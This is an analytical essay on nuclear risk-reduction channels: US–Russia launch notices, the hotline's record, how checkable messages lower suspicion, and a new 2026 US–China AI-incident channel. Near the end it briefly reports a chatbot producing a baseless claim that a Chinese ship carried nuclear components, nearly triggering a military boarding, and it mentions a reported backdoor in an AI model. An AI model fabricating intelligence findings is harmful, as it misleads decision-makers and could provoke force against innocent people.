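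Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had shrunk the senators' plan in order to limit Congress's influence. But Gottemoeller, a former senior arms control official, and Zhukov cite CIA reports that American negotiators had suggested several roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation had insisted on nuclear matters only. Officers who handled a crisis from the centers would also have competed with the leaders and their advisers, which the narrower design avoided. The separate link kept thousands of routine notices off the hotline.

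The American center is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense. Both opened on 1 April 1988 with fax equipment like the hotline's. The United States sent its first treaty notice on 6 April and received the first Soviet one on 2 June.

### How a notice travels

The two governments agree on a format for each type of notice in advance, so the sender mostly fills in dates, places and numbers. Officials do not need a leader's approval for each notice, because their governments approved the exchange when they signed the agreement. Each side writes in its own language. In the original system, operators first coordinated the transmission over a typed side channel, with a printer recording what they typed, and the center then sent the notice by fax. In the 1990s, scanned files replaced the faxes.

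When Russia announces a missile test, a communications officer in Washington receives the notice and gives it to a watch officer, who translates it and drafts a cable for the rest of the government. After a supervisor reviews the cable, the watch officer sends it to the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, among others. Moscow does not have to wait for a political reply, because a launch notice only gives information. The operators also contact each other every two hours to test the link, which shows each side that somebody is on duty at the other end.

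This procedure is fast enough for an event a day away, though it would be too slow for a missile already in flight. It also avoids the main weakness of the 1971 reporting duties, because officials do not have to judge whether a scheduled missile test is dangerous enough to report.

By the end of 1988 the centers had exchanged 1,800 messages, almost all under the treaty that abolished the two countries' intermediate-range missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The American center later took on agreements with dozens of other countries. Its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures for messages sent and received from 2017 to 2022. The totals below leave out a few cyber messages.

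| Agreement | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New START (United States and Russia) | 2,207 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1,191 | 899 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 1,001 | – |
| Others | 216 | 407 |
| Total | 6,258 | 4,976 |

The figures do not list launch notices separately, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that the figures do not measure safety. The two argue that the traffic shows the centers are predictable, reliable and quick, and that whether this lowers the risk depends on who reads the messages and how they react.

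### Two tests of the idea

In January 1995, Norway sent notice of its research rocket launch to the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them through Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. They are probably right, because the center belonged to the Ministry of Defense and already handled American launch notices. However, the center would still have had to pass the notice to the right radar station, and nobody has established where the Norwegian notice was lost.

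On 11 September 2001, after terrorists attacked New York and Washington, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3. The Pentagon's direct link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the American center tell its Russian counterpart about the alert and explain that it was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required the message, but the 1987 agreement allows either government to send additional messages voluntarily as a sign of good will.

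Nixon had given Brezhnev no such explanation for the alert of October 1973. The 2001 message was easy to send and removed a possible source of doubt, but its effect was probably small. The reason for the alert was on television around the world, and Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush and offer help.

### Cyber incidents and the message of October 2016

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. A victim may trace a cyberattack to computers in another country without knowing whether that country's government was responsible. According to the White House statement quoted by Russia Matters, the aim was to reduce the chance that a misunderstood incident could cause a crisis. The two governments would exchange information about incidents through the centers because both centers were staffed at all hours. Their computer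 emergency teams would share technical signs of threats, and a new telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

A working group set up at the same time stopped work after the Ukraine crisis of 2014, but the link between the centers stayed open. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, to warn Moscow against further interference, having already publicly accused the Russian government of hacking American political organizations. The message also said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to cyberspace.

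This was a written message between the two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, under the 2013 arrangement. It was not a use of the 1963 hotline, although Russia Matters lists it as one and journalists called it a message on the "red phone".

American officials believed that the interference was deliberate and wanted it to stop, so they used a channel meant for clearing up doubtful incidents to deliver a warning, as Carter had done with the hotline over Afghanistan. The message had no clear effect. Obama later said that he had seen no further tampering with the election process after he told Putin in September to stop, but that conversation took place weeks before the message. WikiLeaks went on publishing stolen e-mails until the election.

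Governments have made little use of the centers for cyber incidents since then. The American center recorded only 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged with the other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Governments plan missile tests in advance and usually lose nothing by announcing them. But a government that detects a cyberattack may prefer to hide how it found out, and one that carried out the attack will deny it.

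### The joint warning centre that never opened

Governments use launch notices to tell each other about planned launches, but a notice cannot help an officer whose own satellite reports missiles that nobody announced, as Petrov's did in 1983. At the end of 1999, both governments feared that computers might misread the year 2000 and produce false warnings of this kind, so American and Russian officers tried monitoring missile launch data together in Colorado Springs for several weeks.

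In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Putin agreed to create a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share information from their early-warning systems around the clock. The center never opened. Negotiators could not agree on whether Russia could tax the American equipment or who would be liable for accidents during the project. Neither dispute concerned nuclear strategy, and determined leaders could have settled both. But the two governments were soon quarrelling over American missile defences, and relations then worsened further. Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev endorsed the project again in 2009, without result.

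The joint centre would have been most useful for launches by other countries. In 1995 an American officer sitting beside a Russian one could have explained the Norwegian rocket within minutes, and would have had no obvious reason to lie. In a case like Petrov's, the Russians would have been asking the Americans about a suspected American attack. Data from American satellites might have reassured them, but they would have known that the Americans could withhold or alter it.

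### Launch notices after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally, but the United States did not respond. On the day the treaty expired, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) urged both governments to keep announcing launches, and described the notices as a practice under New START. The 1988 agreement separately requires these notices. It has no expiry date, and a government can leave it only after giving 12 months' written notice, which neither is known to have done.

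Russian officials had said well before the expiry that they would keep to the agreement on launch notices. In Interfax's *Vacuum in arms control will appear from Feb 2026*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed Russia's commitment to it and to a 1989 agreement on notices of major strategic exercises. In November 2024, six days after Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with its new Oreshnik missile, he said Moscow would keep informing Washington of test launches to avoid "dangerous mistakes", according to Nukta's *Russia warns US against spiral of escalation* (2024).

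The Oreshnik strike on Dnipro showed that the link could work in wartime. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reported that Russia notified the United States 30 minutes before the launch, and that an American official confirmed the message had come through nuclear risk reduction channels. That was enough time to tell American warning officers what they were about to see, though a full day's notice would have given Washington time to warn Ukraine.

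Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says* that no agreement had required the notice, because Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile. He was right about the 1988 agreement. It is less clear whether Article 4 of the 1971 agreement required notice, since it covers missiles of any range, but Russia could reply that the missile, which flew west to Dnipro, was not heading towards the United States.

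The first prominent case after New START expired came on 12 May 2026, when Russia tested its heavy Sarmat missile. The Kremlin said it had notified the United States, according to SpaceWar. American officials have not publicly confirmed that notice, but they indirectly supported the claim in July, shortly after China test-fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. Martina reports in *US criticizes China for short notice ahead of missile test* that a State Department official complained that China's notice fell well short of the standards of all the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include Russia.

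Most of the other messages between the two centers have stopped. In 2022, New START accounted for nearly all the messages sent under bilateral US–Russian agreements. The New START messages covered inspections, bomber flights and the production and destruction of weapons. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States kept sending its own notices until that June. Launch notices and test messages continued. Each government can therefore still expect notice of the other's missile tests, but it learns much less about movements and changes in the rest of the other's forces.

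China has no launch notification agreement with the United States, though it has had one with Russia since 2009, which also requires 24 hours' notice. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026) report in *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* that China gave the United States and Japan only a few hours' warning of its July test and Australia about 23 hours. They write that the Hague Code of Conduct, a political agreement among 145 countries that China has not joined, requires at least 24 hours' notice. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, says the code does not require this, although members have recommended it.

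On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) also asks for the general class of missile, which the 1988 agreement leaves out. It asks for the planned direction of flight, whereas the 1988 agreement asks for map coordinates of the landing area.

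## Whether the measures lowered the risk of war

Two weeks after the Six-Day War, Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and praised him for opening the hotline exchange, saying that as a result they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon (2017) quote the remark in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* and ask whether the facts support it. Johnson knew how Kosygin's messages had affected him, but not what Kosygin would have done without the line. Nearly every claim for or against the hotline and the accidents agreement has the same difficulty, because it depends on what would have happened without them.

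### The case that they helped

The simplest argument for the hotline is that it let leaders clear up misunderstandings faster. In a speech on 10 June 1963, which Miller quotes, Kennedy hoped that a direct line would prevent "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". The *Liberty* message of 1967 is the best-documented success of this kind. *Call Me Maybe*, a review of the evidence by the charity Founders Pledge, classed about 86% of the hotline messages from the Six-Day War as crisis management, 5% as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear. But these figures describe the messages' purpose rather than their effect, and a single threat can do more harm than many cooperative messages do good.

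Scholars also disagree about what the messages achieved. The Australian defence scholar Desmond Ball thought the tense exchange of 10 June 1967 might have prevented a clash between the superpowers, while Miller thinks the hotline made that morning more dangerous. They read the same texts but disagree about what Moscow would have done if it had sent its threat through an embassy, which the texts cannot show.

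A message about a real nuclear accident would be better evidence, and there is one possible example. According to *Call Me Maybe*, Moscow reportedly used the hotline on 28 December 1984 to tell Washington about a missile launched by mistake, which seemed to be heading for Hamburg but crashed in Finland. This is presumably the stray missile that Eszter Simon places over the Barents Sea. Ball included the case in his work on the hotline, but he seems to have relied on a British tabloid, so the case is weak evidence.

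The second argument is that the measures were prepared in advance. Schelling, whom Miller quotes, pointed out that leaders may have no means of quick communication in a crisis "unless somebody has thought to provide them". Officials chose the wording of the six ATOM codes and the rules for releasing a hotline message when nobody was frightened or short of time. The codes could be valuable even if no government has ever sent one, because they are meant for rare emergencies. But such measures help only if the people on duty think of using them. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, American officers had the codes and are not known to have considered using them.

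Supporters also argue that regular contact helps lower the risk of war. The clearest example involves conventional forces. After Russia intervened in Syria in 2015, American and Russian aircraft were operating over the same country, so the two militaries set up a line between their air operations centres. According to press reports cited by Miller, they used it for up to ten or twelve calls a day. The United States also told Russia where its special forces were so that Russian aircraft would not bomb them, according to Russia Matters. Officers who speak that often can settle a near miss before it reaches their presidents. The presidential hotline never produced this kind of familiarity, because its operators mostly exchanged test messages. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers came closer, but only for routine notices.

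Schelling also wanted the hotline to help end wars. He thought that ending a general nuclear war would be harder than anything a modern government had attempted, and he doubted that any arms control measure mattered more than making sure that enemies at war could still talk. His argument is untested because no general nuclear war has occurred.

### The case that they did little

Some critics doubt that there was much danger for the measures to remove. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that accidents, surprise attacks and runaway escalation have rarely been the main causes of modern wars. If wars come from political quarrels, better communications can do little to prevent them. Most historians now attribute the outbreak of war in Europe in 1914 to deliberate political choices, not to the military timetables that early nuclear strategists blamed.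 American and Japanese leaders knew for months before Pearl Harbor that their quarrel over Japan's conquests made war very likely, though the strategists remembered the attack as coming without warning.

Most of Gavin's examples come from before the missile age. No government in 1914 or 1941 had to decide within half an hour whether an attack was real, and Gavin accepts that the new speed of attack made the strategists' fears understandable. Schelling also wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in December 1960, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," which brings the two views closer together. A false alarm leads to war only if someone decides to fire, and a timely message might change that decision.

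Schelling concluded that governments should constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. By that standard, the hotline and the accidents agreement were modest measures. A leader whose missiles are hidden in submarines can wait until an attack is over before responding, so he has much less reason to act on an alarm. Such forces may well have done more to prevent a mistaken war than any message could.

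Another criticism, which Egilsson makes in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, is that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their usefulness in a crisis. The American line to India, set up in 2015, fits this description, since the two countries were on good terms and an adviser to Obama said that the line was not for managing crises. The criticism is weaker for Washington and Moscow, which had good reason to fear each other's missiles and paid for technical improvements that the public hardly noticed.

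The record of threats over the hotline is more troubling. Schelling, the hotline's best-known advocate, also saw value in frightening an opponent, so the threats were not simply a misuse of a peaceful invention. In July 1961 he advised Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons in a war over Berlin. According to Gavin, he recommended using them to raise the enemy's fear of a wider war and treated the destruction of targets as incidental. A leader in a crisis often wants his rival to feel safe enough not to strike first but frightened enough to give way, and he will use a direct line for both purposes.

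*Call Me Maybe* replies that a threat can also be useful information. Kosygin's message of 10 June 1967 told Johnson how seriously Moscow took the Israeli advance in Syria, and Johnson needed to know that. But Simon and Simon point out that a leader can exchange messages faster than his own sources can report. Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time the two men met, the leaders had exchanged their messages and the crisis was nearly over. If the exchange had gone badly, Sedov's report would have come too late to restrain anyone in Moscow.

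The hotline could also give false comfort, because it might fail in the war it was supposed to help end. Ball wrote in 1991 that it was not designed "to survive or function in a war environment". Its terminals were in or near capitals that an enemy would probably attack, and it depended on satellites and ground stations that the enemy could destroy or disable. Ball wanted a stronger hotline, which he thought would cost very little compared with its possible value. The technical details are secret, and his assessment may be out of date.

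Reassurance could also do harm if governments took an easy first step and then felt they had done enough. Schelling complained in 1984 that the hotline had not led to many other preparations for calming a crisis. Miller answers that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the agreement on incidents at sea extended the idea. There is little evidence that the hotline made American leaders reckless. When they raised the alert in October 1973, they did not use the hotline to explain why, which suggests they were not relying on it to make the alert safe.

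### Would an attacker not say the same?

The hardest objection to answer is that a government planning an attack would lie. Simon and Simon suspect that the first Soviet hotline message, on 5 June 1967, was a diversion. Before the Six-Day War, Soviet premier Kosygin had inspected the hotline machine and remarked that he might need it soon. His message showed little urgency and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had already been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon infer that Soviet leaders had prepared the text in advance to gain time for the Arab armies.

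The same evidence fits a more innocent explanation, since leaders who expect a war may draft a message in advance and then send it without updating it. In their later article on trust, Simon and Simon themselves treat the exchange that began that morning as a move towards cooperation. It is unclear from the text which reading is right. Johnson lost little either way, because he continued to rely on US intelligence.

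During an alarm, the recipient of a message has to judge its honesty within minutes. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to show how much a message can achieve. Imagine a country whose officers put the chance of an attack at a given moment at 0.1%. Their warning system sounds an alarm in 99% of attacks, but also in 1% of quiet cases. When it sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

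(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

Even with this very good system, about ten out of eleven alarms are false, because cases with no attack are far more common than attacks. But a leader deciding whether to fire would still face a frightening chance, about 9%, that the alarm is real.

When the other government then sends a message, the officers convert 9% into odds of about 0.099 to 1. They multiply these odds by the ratio of the chance that an attacker would send such a message to the chance that an innocent government would.

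A bare denial would hardly lower the probability of an attack. Perhaps 99% of innocent governments would send one, but so would 90% of attackers. The odds of an attack would fall from 0.099 to 0.099 × 0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.090, which takes the probability from about 9% to about 8%.

The message might instead contain details that the officers can check at once. It could identify the object on their radar as a research rocket and say where it was launched and where it will come down. If 80% of innocent governments could supply such details but only 5% of attackers could, the new odds are 0.099 × 0.05 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.006, and the probability of an attack falls to about 0.6%.

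The table adds two cases, one in which a government cannot supply the details when asked and one in which a second, independent warning system of the same quality detects nothing. It also gives the results for a crisis in which the officers put the chance of an attack at 1% before the alarm.

| What the officers know | Chance of attack on a calm day | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.1% | 1% |
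| Alarm only | 9% | 50% |
| Alarm and a bare denial | 8% | 48% |
| Alarm and checkable details | 0.6% | 6% |
| Alarm, and no details when asked | 32% | 83% |
| Alarm, but a second system detects nothing | 0.1% | 1% |

A useful message therefore contains information that an innocent government can easily provide and an attacker cannot. If the recipient can check that information, it can believe the message without trusting the sender, and a sincere tone hardly matters. A Chatham House report quoted by Miller claims that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end", but that is true only of bare denials.

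Schelling (2005) had made a similar point before the hotline existed. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, he argued that the rivals' common interest in avoiding false alarms and panic "does not depend on trust and good faith". He recalled that ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged spies so that each would have a source of authentic information.

On 6 June 1967, Johnson denied that American aircraft had joined the Six-Day War, a claim Moscow could check. According to Simon and Simon, Moscow then asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part in the fighting. The crews reported that none had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson about the enquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had privately dropped.

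The invented numbers assume that an innocent government can usually explain the alarm, which overstates the hotline's value. In the best-known false alarms of 1979–83, the fault was in the equipment of the country that received the warning. In September 1983, for example, the Americans could only have denied an attack, without explaining the alarm. The second warning system in the table does better than any message, and officers did rely on other sensors in those alarms. A second system helps only if the two fail independently, as a satellite and a ground radar usually would.

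Asking for details also carries a risk. If officers expect an innocent government to answer and it cannot, their estimate on a calm day rises from 9% to 32%. It would be safer to ask for facts that the other side is certain to have, such as whether it has a test under way. A government that knew which details its rival found convincing could also prepare false ones, so the 5% in the example might rise.

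### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in February 2007 that borrows heavily from the 1971 agreement. It contains the same promise about safeguards and a similar duty to report nuclear accidents immediately, which it extends to accidents that could spread radioactive fallout across the border. The two countries have one line between their foreign ministries and another between their directors of military operations, though Miller notes that one analyst has described the foreign ministries' line as moribund.

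On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. According to *Call Me Maybe*, Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike, and India reportedly did not use its hotline with Pakistan.

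India could argue that it had broken no promise. The 2007 agreement covers accidents relating to nuclear weapons, and this missile was a conventional one. A separate 2005 agreement requires notice only of planned ballistic missile tests. This reading exposes a flaw in the rules, because India had no duty to report the missile even though it was dangerous. Pakistani officers who saw it crossing the border could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

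India had the kind of information that lowers suspicion in the Bayes example. It knew where the missile had come from, that it was unarmed and that no others were following. Pakistan would have found a message saying so easy to believe, but India did not send one over the available line. The flight was so short that a warning would probably have arrived after the crash, but it could still have influenced Pakistan's decision about retaliation. The danger passed because Pakistan held back without one. Indian officers may have spent the first hours finding out what had gone wrong, or hoped to avoid an embarrassing admission.

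Three years later the two countries fought for several days, in a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers that included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan (Perry World House, 2026). The fighting ended on 10 May 2025 after Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop. This gives some support to Schelling's view that enemies need a way to talk to end a war, at least when the war has stayed conventional. But American officials had also been pressing both governments to stop, so the call may only have carried out a decision their leaders had already made.

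### Unanswered calls to Beijing

According to *Call Me Maybe*, China has more hotlines than any other country and a poor record of answering them. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held the crew. The two governments had set up a presidential line a few years earlier, but Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to reach them. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone.

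In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese defence ministry openly refused the call, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

The silence of 2001 may have had an ordinary bureaucratic cause. Officials in a collective leadership hesitate to speak to a foreign government before their superiors have agreed on a position, and a phone call does not speed up that agreement. The Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1967. Simon and Simon estimate that about ten hours passed between the Politburo's decision on what to tell Johnson on 6 June and the dispatch of the message. A written line suits such a government better than a telephone, because officials can receive a message at once and take time to prepare the answer.

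China's refusal of the call in 2023 was a political choice. Refusing a call is a way to protest and can keep an opponent uncertain. Chinese officials have long suspected that safety arrangements would encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. This is the false-comfort objection as the weaker side sees it. If Beijing wants American pilots to be nervous near Hainan, a reliable line works against that aim. A better cable or a clearer procedure would not change this, because the two sides disagree about whether the American flights should take place at all.

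Refusing to answer also affects what the Americans can infer from later silences. American officers who expected a prompt reply and received none during an alarm would have reason to become more suspicious. But if Chinese officials are equally likely to ignore a call whether or not they are planning an attack, the Americans can learn nothing from their silence. The estimate then stays at 9%, and the line neither helps nor harms.

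Neither incident led to fighting. In 2001 diplomats negotiated the crew's release through the American embassy over eleven days, and in 2023 the balloon had already fallen into the sea. Both times the governments had time to wait, which they would not have if one of them saw missiles on its radar.

### Why decades without nuclear war cannot settle the question

In the 63 years since the hotline opened, there has been no nuclear war, and it is tempting to give the hotline some of the credit. A simple calculation shows how little that justifies. Suppose that the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1% without the hotline and the later agreements, and that they cut it in half. The chance of 63 years without a nuclear war is then

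0.99⁶³ ≈ 53% without them, and 0.995⁶³ ≈ 73% with them.

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the measures lowered the risk, because peace was likely whether or not they did. Someone who gave even odds to the claim that the measures had halved a yearly risk of about 1% should raise that estimate only to about 58%. If the yearly risk was always much lower than 1%, the evidence is even weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union had also been nuclear rivals for 14 years without a nuclear war before they had a hotline.

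Other changes in the same period may have lowered the risk of war. Reconnaissance satellites made it much harder to prepare a massive surprise attack in secret, and both countries put more missiles in submarines. *Call Me Maybe* also points out that governments on better terms may be more willing both to set up a hotline and to settle their crises peacefully, even if the hotline itself has no effect. Historians can't separate these influences because there is no Cold War with the same weapons and leaders but no hotline to compare with.

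Researchers could get a little closer to an answer with experiments. The Founders Pledge review proposes crisis games that randomly give some teams a working line to their opponents and leave others to guess their opponents' intentions. It estimates that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost between $25,000 and $50,000, and reports no known experiment of this kind. Players would face no real danger, so their restraint would not prove that a president would show the same. But the games could show which messages people believe when they think an attack may be coming.

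Governments have to decide whether to pay for hotlines before anyone has the answer. *Call Me Maybe* illustrates the stakes with a rough calculation about a line strong enough to survive the start of a nuclear war. It assumes a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, a one-in-five chance that the war becomes an all-out one that kills a billion people, and a line that prevents one in every thousand of those escalations:

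0.01 × 0.2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 2,000 lives a year.

By this estimate, even a very small reduction in the risk of escalation would justify a large expense. But according to the review, nobody knows whether hotlines lower that risk or raise it. If a hotline caused one extra escalation for every thousand that would have happened anyway, it would lead to as many deaths as preventing one in a thousand would avert.

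## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. Some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline memorandum came with a technical annex, but the US and Chinese announcements each gave the new channel a single sentence.

### Two years without formal talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like Article 1 of the accidents agreement, this was a promise about each country's own conduct, without inspection. A government could keep this promise while using AI to detect attacks or to advise the people who decide. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute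 called the principle an important point of agreement, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne. But she also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into their nuclear systems.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no details of its scope, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrow aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a wider agenda, urging the two countries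 to "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen to begin. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how suspicion grew over the summer. Washington debated whether Chinese companies had trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned internal use of the model. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also criticized her own government. She wrote that Beijing had published no clear agenda for the dialogue, so many of the proposed topics came from the United States.

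### From notification to communication

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). He wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave no such detail and called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

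Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported a near miss involving AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, retells the story. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst in the US special operations forces used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship, but at the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

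The commentary's suggestion that this report led to the incident channel is based on how quickly the talks followed, which is weak evidence. Officials had been planning September talks since at least July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and in May Chinese scholars had proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents. Neither government has publicly connected the report to the channel.

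Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi called for safeguards to keep the technology under human control. The White House published the results late on the 25th, and the Chinese government did so on the 26th. The table compares the two English texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

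| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
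| The channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the two sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government kept the ordinary term in its own text, and so did China Economic Net, a state news site, in a commentary welcoming the dialogue. The two governments evidently mean the same technology. However, AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass human abilities, so an official who later read the American text in that sense could decide that an accident with a less capable system was not an "SI incident" and needed no message.

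Bessent had proposed a mechanism for notification, which suggests that certain events would lead to a message. The two governments instead announced a channel for communication, which allows messages but does not require them. On paper, the channel therefore resembles the 1963 hotline more than the reporting duties of the 1971 agreement. The final text also omits Bessent's condition that an incident be one that could affect national security.

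On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the new arrangement. The reporter said that China had long favoured broad international rules for AI, while the United States preferred a limited arrangement for safety and warnings, and that the new one seemed to follow the American preference. According to Sputnik, the Russian news agency, the spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue and other channels. He did not explain how the incident channel would work.

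The leaders also agreed in Washington that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An accident with a military AI system could fall under either the AI channel or the memorandum, and the published terms do not specify which one officials should use.

### The Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. He described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the meeting in Shenzhen the following week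 would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the United States announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

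The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication and coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails or the incident channel. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relations as a whole, which could include the channel.

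The summit therefore produced no published rules for the channel. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected them to meet again there.

### What the two governments have not defined

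Nobody has published a threshold for sending an alert. Bessent has referred to incidents that could affect national security and to "serious" incidents, but neither phrase appears in the September texts. According to Huxiu, the two sides have not settled who would judge whether an incident is a serious threat, or whether one government could set the threshold alone. The accidents agreement let the government that knew about an event judge whether it was a serious threat, and on several occasions that government sent nothing.

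The two governments have also not announced who will staff the channel. Bessent led the American side in the talks, but the Treasury does not regulate AI models, and the State Department runs the American end of the risk reduction link with Moscow. Huxiu noted that no Chinese agency had clearly taken responsibility. The governments have not said publicly whether the channel will carry speech or text, or whether anyone will monitor it at night.

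What would happen after a message was sent is just as unclear. The published terms do not require either side to acknowledge an alert, answer questions, send further details or keep a report confidential. The six ATOM codes came five years after the accidents agreement, so a slow start is normal. But for now, an American official who sent an alert would not know who in Beijing would read it or whether to expect an answer.

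### A standing dialogue on incidents

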